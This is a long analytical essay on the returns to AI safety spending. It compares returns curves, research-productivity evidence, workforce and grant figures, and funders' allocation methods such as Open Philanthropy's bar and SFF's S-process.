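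The ratio of average to marginal efficacy is (exp(αx) − 1) / (αx). It is 1.4 when spending has removed half of the removable risk, 3.9 at 90 percent and 21 at 99 percent. The floor φ cancels out because raising it makes every dollar less effective by the same factor.

A saturating curve is almost straight at the beginning, where a logarithm is steepest. Jones's baseline guess is that spending a year's entire GDP would halve the removable risk, so the ratio is only about 1.003 after a year of spending 1 percent of GDP. Anyone who adopts his curve in effect assumes constant returns at any budget AI safety is likely to have soon.

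*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a different curve that also has diminishing returns. The hazard is proportional to (1 − s)^β, where s is the share of possible consumption that a society gives up for safety and β is greater than 1. With β = 2, the ratio of average to marginal returns is 1.06 when society gives up a tenth of its possible consumption and 1.5 when it gives up half. The hazard also rises with the level of technology, so a society that keeps s fixed becomes less safe as it advances.

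### Equal steps in the hazard

Gan measures safety knowledge by its effect on the hazard. Each ln 2 (about 0.69) units of knowledge halves all later hazard, however low it already is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, gives a worked case in which each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute in safety research. Meeting a ceiling on the monthly hazard then takes at least 17.2 months, or about six halvings. Each month of work cuts the hazard by the same proportion, so returns to time are constant on this proportional scale.

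These returns are not constant in the probability of catastrophe, which e(x) measures. If H is the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole dangerous period), the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). The table shows how repeatedly halving H changes this probability from three starting points, assuming that the knowledge exists before the dangerous period begins.

| Halvings of cumulative hazard | Risk, starting at 10% | Risk, starting at 75% | Risk, starting at 99% |
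|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 75.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 29.3% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 15.9% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8.3% | 25.0% |

Starting from 10 percent, each halving removes about half as many percentage points as the one before, and the curve is almost the same as Jones's with φ = 1. From 75 percent, Gan's reference scenario, the first four halvings remove 25, 21, 13 and 8 points. From 99 percent, they remove 9, 22, 25 and 19 points, so returns rise before they fall.

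The slope of the risk is proportional to H × exp(−H), so it is steepest at H = 1, where the risk is 63 percent. People who put the baseline risk well above that should expect early safety work to reduce it only a little and later work to reduce it more, even if researchers make steady progress. Those who put it at 10 percent should expect diminishing returns from the start.

In Gan's model, the knowledge builds up while the hazard is present, which further lowers the value of late work. A halving that comes near the end of the dangerous period reduces only the little hazard that remains.

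### Increasing returns

Returns can also rise at first for reasons unrelated to hazards, the simplest being fixed costs. Suppose a programme must spend F on staff, equipment and secure facilities before it can do anything, and after that its results grow with the square root of the remaining money. If x is total spending, the ratio of average to marginal efficacy is 2 × (x − F) / x. This ratio is below 1 until spending reaches 2F, so up to that point each new dollar achieves more than the average dollar already spent. A funder who can't afford 2F gets a better average return by contributing to an existing programme than by starting a smaller one.

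A field may also need a critical mass, for instance enough researchers to check one another's work and supervise newcomers. And some results help only when complete. A scheme for verifying a treaty on AI development may be worth little if inspectors can check only nine of the ten things they need to. All of these give an S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, use such a curve for the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. They define a quantity called preparedness, which combines a stock of safety research with a stock of influence over AI developers. The chance of success is

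1 / (1 + exp(−l × (S − S₀))),

where S is preparedness, S₀ is the level at which success is as likely as failure, and l sets how sharply the odds change around it. Suppose for illustration that each unit of money adds one unit of preparedness, that S₀ is 50 and that l is 0.1. The ratio is then 0.4 after 50 units of spending, reaches 1 at about 67 units and is 15 at 100. A funder relying on the average would undervalue the next dollar by a factor of 2.5 at 50 units and overvalue it fifteenfold at 100.

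In Cook and Corlouer's full model, however, money itself has diminishing returns throughout. The best achievable score (the chance of success, with later success discounted by 2 percent a year) is 0.09 with an endowment of $400 million, 0.22 with $2 billion, 0.32 with $4 billion, 0.39 with $6 billion and 0.67 with $40 billion. An extra billion dollars therefore adds about 0.08 between $400 million and $2 billion, 0.05 between $2 billion and $4 billion, and less than 0.01 between $6 billion and $40 billion. At $4 billion, the average gain per dollar is a little under twice the marginal gain. The S-shape probably disappears because the model also has steeply diminishing returns to spending within any one year, and because the date of AGI's arrival is uncertain, which smooths out the steep part of the curve.

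The S-shape still affects the best plan. With a tenth of the $4 billion, a funder in the model does best by saving first to reach the steep part later, and with ten times as much it should spend at a much higher rate. The dollar figures are dated. Cook and Corlouer estimated the $4 billion in October 2022 as a rough share of about $32 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement. More than half of the $32 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange collapsed the following month.

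The question of whether AI safety ever had increasing returns came up in the comments on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a forum post about existential risks (risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss). One commenter expected the world to spend tens of billions of dollars on these risks over the coming decades, perhaps hundreds, and thought marginal returns would then be 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion, which is roughly consistent with logarithmic returns.

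Another commenter replied that there might be no low-hanging fruit, because research on AI risk seemed "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers hadn't settled on shared methods or even shared questions. This commenter was also unsure whether past efforts other than building up the field had done more good than harm. The first commenter partly agreed, but still guessed that returns were logarithmic throughout, except perhaps for slightly increasing returns over the first $100 million or the first 100 people. A third participant found logarithmic returns reasonable and had used them in cost-effectiveness estimates, but only for about the first $3 billion spent on AGI safety.

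These are guesses, and nobody in the exchange offered data. Even if the guess about the first $100 million is right, it matters little to a donor today, since funders had already spent about $365 million on safety research and influence by 2022, by Cook and Corlouer's estimate. A new specialty within AI safety could still go through its own early phase, when a small grant may look useless only because it is too small.

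The reply about low-hanging fruit is harder to dismiss. In a field without settled methods, researchers can't tell easy problems from hard ones, so early returns may resemble those under Cotton-Barratt's naive selection, in which researchers spread their effort over all problems. A discovery that settles the methods could then make the next million dollars more valuable than the previous million, which can't happen on a smooth concave curve. If some early work did harm, e(x) would have been negative for a time.

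Returns to safety work could also increase if the danger lasts for ever. If humanity faced a constant hazard of 0.2 percent a year, it could expect to survive for 500 years. Halving the hazard would add 500 years, and halving it again would add another 1,000. If each halving took the same funding and effort, returns measured in expected years of survival would grow exponentially. The argument requires each reduction to last for ever, and even a small hazard that stays constant for ever makes an eventual catastrophe certain, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula for survival implies. The argument is weaker for AI if, as Gan's baseline assumes, the danger ends once people have brought very powerful systems safely under control.

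### Crowding and exhaustion

Returns can fall within a year through crowding, when researchers duplicate one another's work or compete for the same few supervisors and chips. They can also fall over the life of a field through exhaustion, as people solve the easy problems and leave the hard ones. A curve of returns against total spending combines the two effects.

Cook and Corlouer treat the two separately. Leaving out the rate at which old research goes out of date, their equation is

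research added in a year = (spending that year)^m × (research so far)^n.

An m below 1 represents crowding. They guess that m is 0.3, so doubling a year's spending yields only 23 percent more research. A negative n represents exhaustion, and a positive n means that past research makes new research cheaper, perhaps by splitting a big question into parts that more people can work on. They couldn't tell which effect was stronger, so they set n to 0, with a 90 percent interval from −1.5 to 1. Cook, who chose the values, reports spending only about five minutes on some of them.

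The distinction between crowding and exhaustion matters most for deciding when to spend. Suppose a funder has 100 units of money, and a dangerous system is equally likely to arrive at the end of year five or year ten. If there is only crowding, each year's research might be the square root of that year's spending, and total research is the sum across years. If there is only exhaustion, total research might be the square root of all spending to date.

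| Schedule | Crowding only: research by year 5 / year 10 | Average | Exhaustion only: research by year 5 / year 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 in year one | 10 / 10 | 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 |
| 20 a year for five years | 22.4 / 22.4 | 22.4 | 10 / 10 | 10 |
| 16 a year for five years, then 4 a year | 20 / 30 | 25 | 8.9 / 10 | 9.5 |
| 10 a year for ten years | 15.8 / 31.6 | 23.7 | 7.1 / 10 | 8.5 |

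With crowding, spending everything in year one is the worst plan and achieves less than half as much as the best one. With exhaustion, the funder loses nothing by spending everything at once, and does better that way if the system might arrive before year five.

The advice changes again if the arrival date is known. Suppose the system will certainly arrive at the end of year ten and savings earn 5 percent a year. If only exhaustion applies, the funder should wait until the last year. By then the 100 units will have grown to 155, which buys 12.5 units of research instead of 10. If only crowding applies, the same delay would produce 12.5 units of research, compared with 31.6 from steady spending.

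Cook and Corlouer's results partly fit this. In their model, the best rate of spending rises when crowding is weaker and when n is positive. To their surprise, it also rises when n is negative. They left that last result for later work, but the table suggests it may occur because exhaustion alone gives no reason to spread spending out.

Crowding eases as a field trains more people and builds more organisations, so a poor return on this year's marginal grant is weak evidence of the return on the same grant in five years. Exhaustion doesn't ease by itself, although new kinds of AI system can bring new easy problems. They can also make old answers useless. Cook and Corlouer guessed that if AGI didn't arrive until 2050, between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful.

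Gan's model includes crowding but not exhaustion. Extra compute in a given month has diminishing returns, because the part of learning that depends on compute grows with its square root. But each month at a fixed share of compute adds as much knowledge as the month before. This makes early and steady work look better than it would if the model assumed that easy discoveries run out.

Money does not explain all of these effects. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, weighs several reasons for working earlier or later, including the risk of misjudging distant needs and the value of setting a field's course early. He also considers serial depth, meaning that some work has to happen in sequence, which strengthens the case against waiting even if the total budget is large.

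### Telling the shapes apart

Curves that fit the same past result can imply very different future returns. Suppose a field has spent $10 billion and removed 10 percent of the baseline risk, an average of 1 percent per billion. The table shows the rate per billion at which the next dollars would reduce risk on each curve. The two curves that need a starting size begin at $100 million.

| Shape | Ratio of average to marginal efficacy | Rate of the next dollars, per billion | Observation that would point to it |
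|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1% | The newest grants achieve as much as the oldest |
| Isoelastic, η = 0.5 | 1/(1−η) = 2 | 0.5% | Each doubling of the total cuts the value of the next dollar by the same fraction, less than half |
| Logarithmic | ln(x/a) = 4.6 | 0.22% | Each doubling of the total halves the value of the next dollar |
| Isoelastic, η = 2 | ((x/a)^(η−1) − 1)/(η−1) = 99 | 0.01% | Each doubling cuts the value by much more than half, and total results level off |
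| Saturating, all risk removable (φ = 1) | (exp(αx) − 1)/(αx) = 1.05 | 0.95% | Each equal *amount* of new money, not each doubling, cuts the value by the same fraction, and early on the cut is tiny |
| Saturating, a fifth removable (φ = 0.2) | the same formula = 1.44 | 0.69% | As above, but some kinds of failure persist however much people spend |
| S-shaped | Below 1 at first, then above 1 | More than 1% on the early part, less than 1% later | Large programmes achieve more per dollar than small ones, or results arrive only when a project is complete |
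| Crowding, on any of these | Depends on spending this year as well as on the total | Recovers if spending pauses or the field trains more people | Returns are better after a lean year than after a boom year with the same total behind it |
| Exhaustion, on any of these | Depends on the total | Doesn't recover after a pause | Returns are the same after a lean year and a boom year with the same total behind them |

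## Evidence on how fast returns fall and where AI safety stands

To choose among these curves, a funder would need a long record of what a field spent and what it achieved. AI safety is too young to have one, but several scholars have used records from other kinds of research to estimate how fast returns fall.

### Discoveries and theorems

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued for logarithmic returns in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher started from the observation that "first-rate" discoveries arrived at a steady rate while scientific resources grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. If a science doubles its total resources every fifteen years and makes four first-rate discoveries a year, each doubling yields sixty discoveries, whether the total goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion.

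Rescher attributed the pattern to the limits of scientific instruments, but Cotton-Barratt thinks this can explain it in only a fairly narrow range of fields. Cotton-Barratt had arrived at a logarithmic relationship from theory before he came across Rescher's work, so he did not build his model to fit Rescher's data.

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, compared the total number of contributors with the number of first-rate contributors in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The first-rate number grew with the logarithm of the total, as Rescher's principle holds, except in the early phases of each discipline, when it grew more like the square root. On a square-root curve, a discipline that grows from 100 contributors to 400 might go from 10 first-rate people to 20. The value of one more contributor halves over that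 stretch, whereas on a logarithmic curve it falls by three quarters. In the isoelastic notation, η was about 0.5 for the young disciplines and about 1 for the mature ones.

The fit was loose. The ratio of first-rate contributors to (logarithmic) effort fluctuated a good deal, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that science moves in cycles. The result also depended on what he counted. The higher the standard of quality, the more slowly the count grew. Over the same century of mathematics, returns diminished when he counted first-rate contributors but were constant or even increasing when he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms.

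### Research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) assembled much broader evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (This is the Charles Jones who proposed the saturating curve.) They define research productivity as the growth rate of something useful, such as crop yields, divided by the number of effective researchers, which they calculate by dividing the research budget by the wage of highly educated workers.

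The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The pace has held for nearly half a century, but keeping it up takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

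Drug research shows a similar decline. Cotton-Barratt cites American drug approvals as a case of steady output from exponentially growing resources, and Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) give figures in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*. Research effort rose ninefold from 1970. Approvals per researcher fell elevenfold by 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of their 1970 level by 2014. Bloom and colleagues warn that a simple count of approvals ignores how important each drug is.

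In the isoelastic notation, if effort grows by a factor G while output per unit of effort falls by a factor F, then η is ln F / ln G. The last column below applies this formula to the published factors, assuming that accumulated research grew about as fast as yearly research. The resulting values are not estimates by Bloom and colleagues.

| Research | Output | Growth in effort | Fall in output per unit of effort | Implied η |
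|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | Productivity growth | 23-fold | 41-fold | 1.2 |
| Computer chips, 1971 to 2014 | Percentage growth in density | 18-fold | 18-fold | 1.0 |
| New drugs, 1970 to 2014 | Approvals | 9-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 |
| Heart disease, 1968 to 2011 | Years of life saved, per clinical trial | 24-fold | 25-fold | 1.0 |
| Breast cancer, 1975 to 2006 | Years of life saved, per clinical trial | 16-fold | 23-fold | 1.1 |
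| All cancers, 1975 to 2006 | Years of life saved, per clinical trial | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | 0.6 |
| All cancers, 1975 to 2006 | Years of life saved, per publication | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 0.15 |

Most of the values lie between 0.6 and 1.2, which reasonably supports the logarithm as a default and a somewhat slower decline as the main alternative. But the two rows for all cancers cover the same years, and the implied η differs fourfold depending on whether trials or publications are used to measure effort. For drugs, ending the series in 2007 would give an η slightly above 1.

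Values near 1 also appear whenever output holds steady while effort grows, whatever the cause. If something other than research effort sets the pace, such as the years a clinical trial takes, extra spending will look less and less productive even though the remaining ideas are no harder to find. Crowding may also explain part of the fall. Bloom and colleagues tested this by assuming that doubling the number of researchers adds only 68 percent to effective research. Under that assumption, research productivity for the whole economy fell 4.1 percent a year instead of 5.3 percent, and nearly all the other declines remained.

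Research productivity has sometimes risen. One of their two measures for cotton seed shows a slight rise, and cancer research became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s before a long fall. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain from one published cancer trial dropped from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one. They conclude that finding new ideas may get easier in some areas before it gets harder, which would fit the S-shaped curve.

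Research productivity can fall quickly over time even when returns diminish only mildly. In semiconductors it has fallen by 6.8 percent a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. Yet semiconductors have the mildest diminishing returns of all the cases Bloom and colleagues studied, because their measure compares the fall in research productivity with the progress made. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year, so research productivity fell by about 0.2 percent for each 1 percent of progress, compared with more than 3 percent in the whole economy. Productivity in chips fell quickly because companies kept adding researchers. AI safety is adding people faster still, so a quick fall in what each new grant achieves would be weak evidence that the field is running out of good problems.

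### Objections to the pattern

Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found the same decline among firms in China and Germany. Clancy reviews this and other work in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and broadly agrees. He considers the objection that researchers now pursue goals the measure misses, such as crops that need less pesticide. Research effort on corn has grown six- to twentyfold, so for productivity to have stayed constant, the share of the work aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 percent, which he finds hard to believe.

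Clancy also describes Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis on machine learning, the field closest to AI safety. Besiroglu measured effort by the number of different authors publishing on a topic. In computer vision that number rose about tenfold, but progress on standard benchmarks did not speed up.

Two recent papers dispute the conclusion for the American economy. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending have risen. Firms' growth, after allowing for their patents, has declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, reports that the marginal returns to research rose sharply. It attributes the economy's slow growth partly to rivalry between firms, which makes each firm's discoveries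 obsolete sooner.

The dispute is partly about whether to measure how much research money buys, how many results the research yields, or how much good the results do. Fort and colleagues find no decline in the results that research yields, but a decline in the good those results do. In AI safety, grants could yield as many papers per dollar as ever while each paper reduced risk by less, for instance because companies adopted fewer of the methods.

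### The gap between these measures and risk

None of these measures is a probability of catastrophe. The heart disease measure comes closest because it tracks the fall in the death rate, though some of that fall may have causes outside medical research. But heart disease kills many people every year, so researchers can see the rate change, and no comparable data series exists for AI catastrophes.

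The choice of units is a further problem. Bloom and colleagues count each doubling of chip density as equal progress, which suits computing. Clancy shows how measuring proportional growth can mislead elsewhere, using the example of cooks who invent one new recipe a year. Their collection grows by 10 percent a year when they have ten recipes and by 1 percent when they have a hundred, although inventing a recipe hasn't become any harder.

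For safety, the nearest equivalent to doubling chip density would be halving the hazard, as in Gan's model. Suppose each halving took more researchers than the last, as each doubling of density has. At a baseline risk of 10 percent, each halving would also remove fewer percentage points of risk than the last, so returns would fall even faster than the chip figures suggest. At 99 percent, each of the early halvings would remove more percentage points than the one before, which would partly offset the growing number of researchers needed. An η borrowed from another field is therefore a guess about how quickly safety research gets harder, and a funder would still have to estimate how research translates into risk.

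### People

In 2022, the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers were working on AI safety, about 300 on technical research and 100 on governance, policy and other non-technical work. By September 2025, the total was about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work.

Both totals come from listing organisations, reading their websites and judging how many of their staff work on safety. The 2025 list has 70 technical entries, more than 50 of them founded in 2020 or later, and 45 non-technical ones. The method counts people at safety organisations rather than everyone who does safety research, so it misses university researchers who divide their time between alignment and general work on language models. It also includes few Chinese groups. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley appears with 10 people, but a researcher there put the number nearer 18. Other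 errors inflate the total. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

The comparison between the two years is less reliable than either total, because the 2022 technical count included about 80 independent researchers, academics and others outside the listed organisations, and the 2025 list has no such category. Counted the same way in both years, the technical workforce probably more than doubled.

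The fivefold growth in non-technical work, however, is probably exaggerated. Of the 489 non-technical people on the 2025 list, 294 work at organisations that already existed in 2022, which is almost three times the non-technical count for 2022. Part of the increase must come from a wider definition. The count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge rose from 4 people in 2022 to 25 in 2025, and someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 were relevant to the risks from very powerful AI.

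Using headcounts also assumes that everyone is equally productive. Under Price's law, a rule of thumb, half the work comes from a number of people equal to the square root of the total, which would be 20 people out of 400 and 33 out of 1,100. The field's effective size has grown by less than its headcount if funders and employers found the best people first, and by more if the best people joined later, once salaries rose and the subject became respectable.

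### Papers

Papers accepted at the three largest machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) include safety work done outside the safety organisations. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by their titles and abstracts, and labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
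| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Most of the growth in papers comes from outside the organisations on the headcount lists. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026. Either many people outside the field, as the headcounts define it, now do safety research, or researchers have learned to describe ordinary work in safety terms. The classification can't show which, because it is based on subject matter and doesn't measure how much a paper bears on catastrophe.

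The count also misses preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears. This may be why only 9 of the 2,328 papers are about control (ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm), while 657 are about interpretability. If the difference in effort is even partly real, the two topics are at very different points on their returns curves, which a single figure for the whole field doesn't show.

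Papers are also an awkward measure because they are both a result of research and a proxy for effort. Bloom and colleagues use medical publications to measure effort, and that is also the better way to read AI safety papers, because nobody knows how much risk a paper removes.

### Money

Philanthropic grants are the easiest part of AI safety funding to add up. In 2025, Coefficient Giving published AI safety grants worth about $400 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed about $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million, Macroscopic Ventures about $30 million, Schmidt Sciences $10 million and the grant platform Manifund $6 million. The total is about $540 million, though this counts some money twice where one funder gives through another, and omits some grants because Coefficient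 Giving doesn't publish them all. These funders and some newer ones may together give about three times as much in 2026.

In 2022, the main funders gave about $117 million, including about $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, which shut down that November and may never have paid all of it.

Company spending is much less certain. A 2023 estimate put the combined safety spending of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, by multiplying the size of each safety team by twice the typical salary. The same method gives about $45 million for the three large companies using 2025 headcounts. But those headcounts are small (15 technical people at OpenAI, for example), and the method makes little allowance for the chips the teams use, which may cost more than the teams themselves.

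For governments, staff numbers are more informative than budgets. The 2025 lists include about 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Coefficient Giving. The three sources together would total well above half a billion dollars for 2025, but the figure depends mostly on how much company work and compute one counts as safety.

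### What the growth implies

On a logarithmic curve, marginal efficacy is proportional to 1/x. If the headcounts stand for x, growth from 400 to 1,100 means that one more researcher in 2025 removes 400/1,100, or about 36 percent, of the risk that one more would have removed in 2022, all else equal. If marginal efficacy falls with the square root of the total, as Wagner-Döbler's result for young disciplines suggests, the figure is about 60 percent. The choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of curve:

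| Measure of the field | 2022 | 2025 | Growth | Marginal efficacy in 2025 as a share of 2022, logarithmic | The same, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical workers | 300 | 600 | 2-fold | 50% | 71% |
| All workers | 400 | 1,100 | 2.75-fold | 36% | 60% |
| Philanthropic grants | $117 million | $541 million | 4.6-fold | 22% | 47% |
| Conference papers | 48 | 744 | 15.5-fold | 6% | 25% |

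The grants row shows the fall in the marginal return to a dollar, and the two worker rows show the fall for an additional person. Grants grew faster than headcount partly because the cost per person rose, and some of the money buys compute or trains newcomers. The papers row probably overstates the growth in effort, since much of that work came from researchers already working on related topics.

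All these figures are yearly flows, which are the right measure for crowding, but the returns curve depends on accumulated effort. Suppose the workforce grew by 28 percent a year until 2022, which is one estimate for the technical workforce, and then by 40 percent a year to reach 1,100. The field would have accumulated about 1,800 researcher-years by the end of 2022 and 4,300 by the end of 2025, 2.3 times as many. Marginal efficacy would then be 43 percent of its 2022 level on the logarithmic curve and 65 percent on the square-root one.

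In Cotton-Barratt's version of the model for AI, the value of a dollar depends on the total work done before a deadline. On this view, a funder in 2022 who correctly foresaw the field's growth should already have valued a dollar less because of it. The growth since 2022 lowers the value of a dollar only if it has raised the total work people expect the field to do before the deadline.

### What else has changed since 2022

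The comparison holds everything else fixed, but researchers now have much stronger models to study, which lets them work on problems they could hardly have worked on before. The number of conference papers on scheming and deception, monitoring, and tests for dangerous capabilities grew from almost zero over these years. Some of the new problems are probably easy, which would raise marginal efficacy. If some older results no longer apply to current models, the field is also at an earlier point on its curve of diminishing returns.

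Researchers also have better tools, above all AI systems that write and run code, but these raise the value of an additional researcher by less than they raise each researcher's output. If tools double everyone's output, one more researcher adds twice as much work, but to a field that is also producing twice as much. If value grows with the logarithm of yearly output, the two effects cancel exactly. If it grows with the square root, the new researcher's contribution rises by 41 percent. In practice there would be some gain on the logarithmic curve too, because the tools don't multiply the work done before researchers had them.

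The workforce has become less experienced. If the counts are accurate, at least 64 percent of the people in the field in 2025 had joined since 2022. These newcomers need supervision from a much smaller group of experienced people, so the average researcher-year may be worth less now but more later.

Finally, the risk may have changed, and the value of one more researcher rises in proportion to it. Someone who put the baseline risk at 5 percent in 2022 and puts it at 10 percent now should value a new researcher at 73 percent of the 2022 level on the logarithmic curve and 121 percent on the square-root one. Their estimate of the risk would have to rise 2.75-fold to cancel the logarithmic decline. That is impossible for anyone whose 2022 estimate was above about 36 percent, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

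### Direct estimates of risk removed

Nobody appears to have measured how much each dollar or researcher devoted to AI safety reduces the risk of catastrophe, and no expert survey seems to have asked about this in a way that would produce a returns curve. The estimates in use, including those of Shulman and Thornley and of Cook and Corlouer, are judgements.

Cotton-Barratt calibrates a logarithmic curve for medical research with two observations. If spending grows by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, then each 3 percent increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. AI safety has rough figures for the growth of its resources but no comparable figure for its progress.

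A survey could provide a substitute by asking experts for the probability of catastrophe if the field's effort were half its present level, unchanged, or doubled. Answers of 10, 9 and 8 percent would fit logarithmic returns, because each doubling of effort removes the same amount of risk. Answers of 10, 9 and 7.6 percent would fit square-root returns, and 10, 9 and 7 percent would fit constant returns. These answers would still be opinions about an event that has never happened, and the logarithmic and square-root answers differ by only 0.4 percentage points, which is a smaller difference than most people can judge for a probability of this kind.

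## Dividing a safety budget across projects and years

A funder with a fixed budget removes the most risk when the last dollar spent on each project it supports removes the same amount. If the last dollar spent on interpretability removed more risk than the last dollar spent on governance, moving a dollar from governance to interpretability would lower total risk. A project gets nothing if even its first dollar would remove less risk than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

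Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, uses this rule in its global health work. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) illustrates it with malaria and childhood cancer. In 2019, malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while cancers killed about 7,420 in high-income countries. Preventive malaria drugs cost $5 to $6.50 per child per year. A grantmaker who wanted to save children's lives would fund the cheapest malaria work first, then more expensive malaria work, and would turn to cancer only when another dollar would save as many lives there. Oehlsen adds that no existing philanthropy is large enough to reach that point.

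### Two projects

Suppose a funder has $80 million to divide between two projects, and each doubling of a project's total funding removes another 1 percent of the baseline risk. Project A started to show results at $1 million and has now received $64 million, so six doublings have removed 6 percent. Project B has high fixed costs and started to show results at $8 million. It has received $16 million, so it has removed 1 percent.

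A averages 0.094 percent per million dollars and B averages 0.063, but the next million would remove only 0.022 percent in A, compared with 0.087 percent in B. The funder should therefore give B the first $48 million, which brings it level with A, and split the remaining $32 million evenly.

| How the funder divides the $80 million | To A | To B | Further share of baseline risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
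| Everything to the better average | $80 million | $0 | 1.17% |
| In proportion to the averages | $48 million | $32 million | 2.39% |
| Half each | $40 million | $40 million | 2.51% |
| Everything to B | $0 | $80 million | 2.58% |
| Equal marginal returns | $16 million | $64 million | 2.64% |

Putting the whole budget into the project with the best past average is by far the worst of the five choices. The other four give similar results, and even an equal split falls only about 5 percent short of the best. A funder that avoids the worst choice can get the return curves somewhat wrong and still do well.

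The faster returns diminish, the more evenly a budget should be divided. If one project is twice as effective as another at every level of funding, it should get 2^(1/η) times as much money in total, which is twice as much on a logarithmic curve (η = 1) but more than six times as much at η = 0.375. A funder who assumes logarithmic returns when η is lower will therefore spread its money too evenly. These totals include what other funders give, so a project that looks excellent may need nothing more from the next donor.

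### Open Philanthropy's bar

A large foundation can't compare every pair of grants, so it may set a minimum benefit per dollar, or bar, and fund each programme until its next grant would fall below it. Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, describe raising the bar for health and wellbeing grants. In July 2022, a dollar had to do roughly 1,100 to 1,200 times as much good as an extra dollar of income for someone earning $50,000. By October 2023, it had to do slightly over 2,000 times as much.

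A higher bar should cut some programmes much more than others. Berger and Oehlsen assume that returns to research and advocacy are roughly logarithmic, because such work depends on people. They expect returns to fall more slowly for GiveWell's top charities, which mostly distribute goods such as malaria drugs. On a logarithmic curve, raising the bar from 1,150 to 2,000 cuts the amount worth spending by 43 percent. With the η of 0.375 that Open Philanthropy has used for GiveWell, the same increase cuts it by 77 percent. Open Philanthropy reduced its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year, a fall of 71 percent. This is at best a loose check on the exponents, because the curve applies to all donors' money together and Open Philanthropy also wanted to give GiveWell time to adjust.

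The bar is also less strict in practice than in theory. About three quarters of the foundation's own health and wellbeing spending projected for 2024 came from budgets it had already promised to programme staff, and Berger and Oehlsen expected some individual grants to fall below the bar. AI safety is in a separate portfolio, for global catastrophic risks, so this bar doesn't apply to it. The assumption of logarithmic returns carries over more easily, because Open Philanthropy tends to make it for grantmaking in general and AI safety grants pay mostly for research and advocacy.

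### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses its own software to help divide Jaan Tallinn's money. According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, the S stands for simulation, and Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method. Funders choose a group of recommenders, who read the applications, meet several times to discuss them, and use the software to produce suggested grants, but the funders make the final decisions.

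For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing what each successive dollar would be worth to that applicant. Three settings define it: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar is worth nothing, and how the curve bends in between. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much the funder values letting each of them direct another dollar. The software then allocates the money in small steps, typically $1,000:

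1. The funder's next $1,000 goes to the recommender whose curve is highest at that point.
2. The recommender's curves send it to the application where it is worth most, given what that application has already received from everybody.
3. The software moves down the curves accordingly and repeats the process until the money runs out.

In a hypothetical round, a funder has $400,000 and two recommenders, Ann and Ben. The funder's curve for Ann starts at 10 and falls linearly to zero at $500,000. The curve for Ben starts at 6 and falls linearly to zero at $300,000. Ann directs the first $200,000, which brings her curve down to 6, where Ben's starts. They then split the remaining $200,000 equally, so Ann directs $300,000 in total and Ben directs $100,000.

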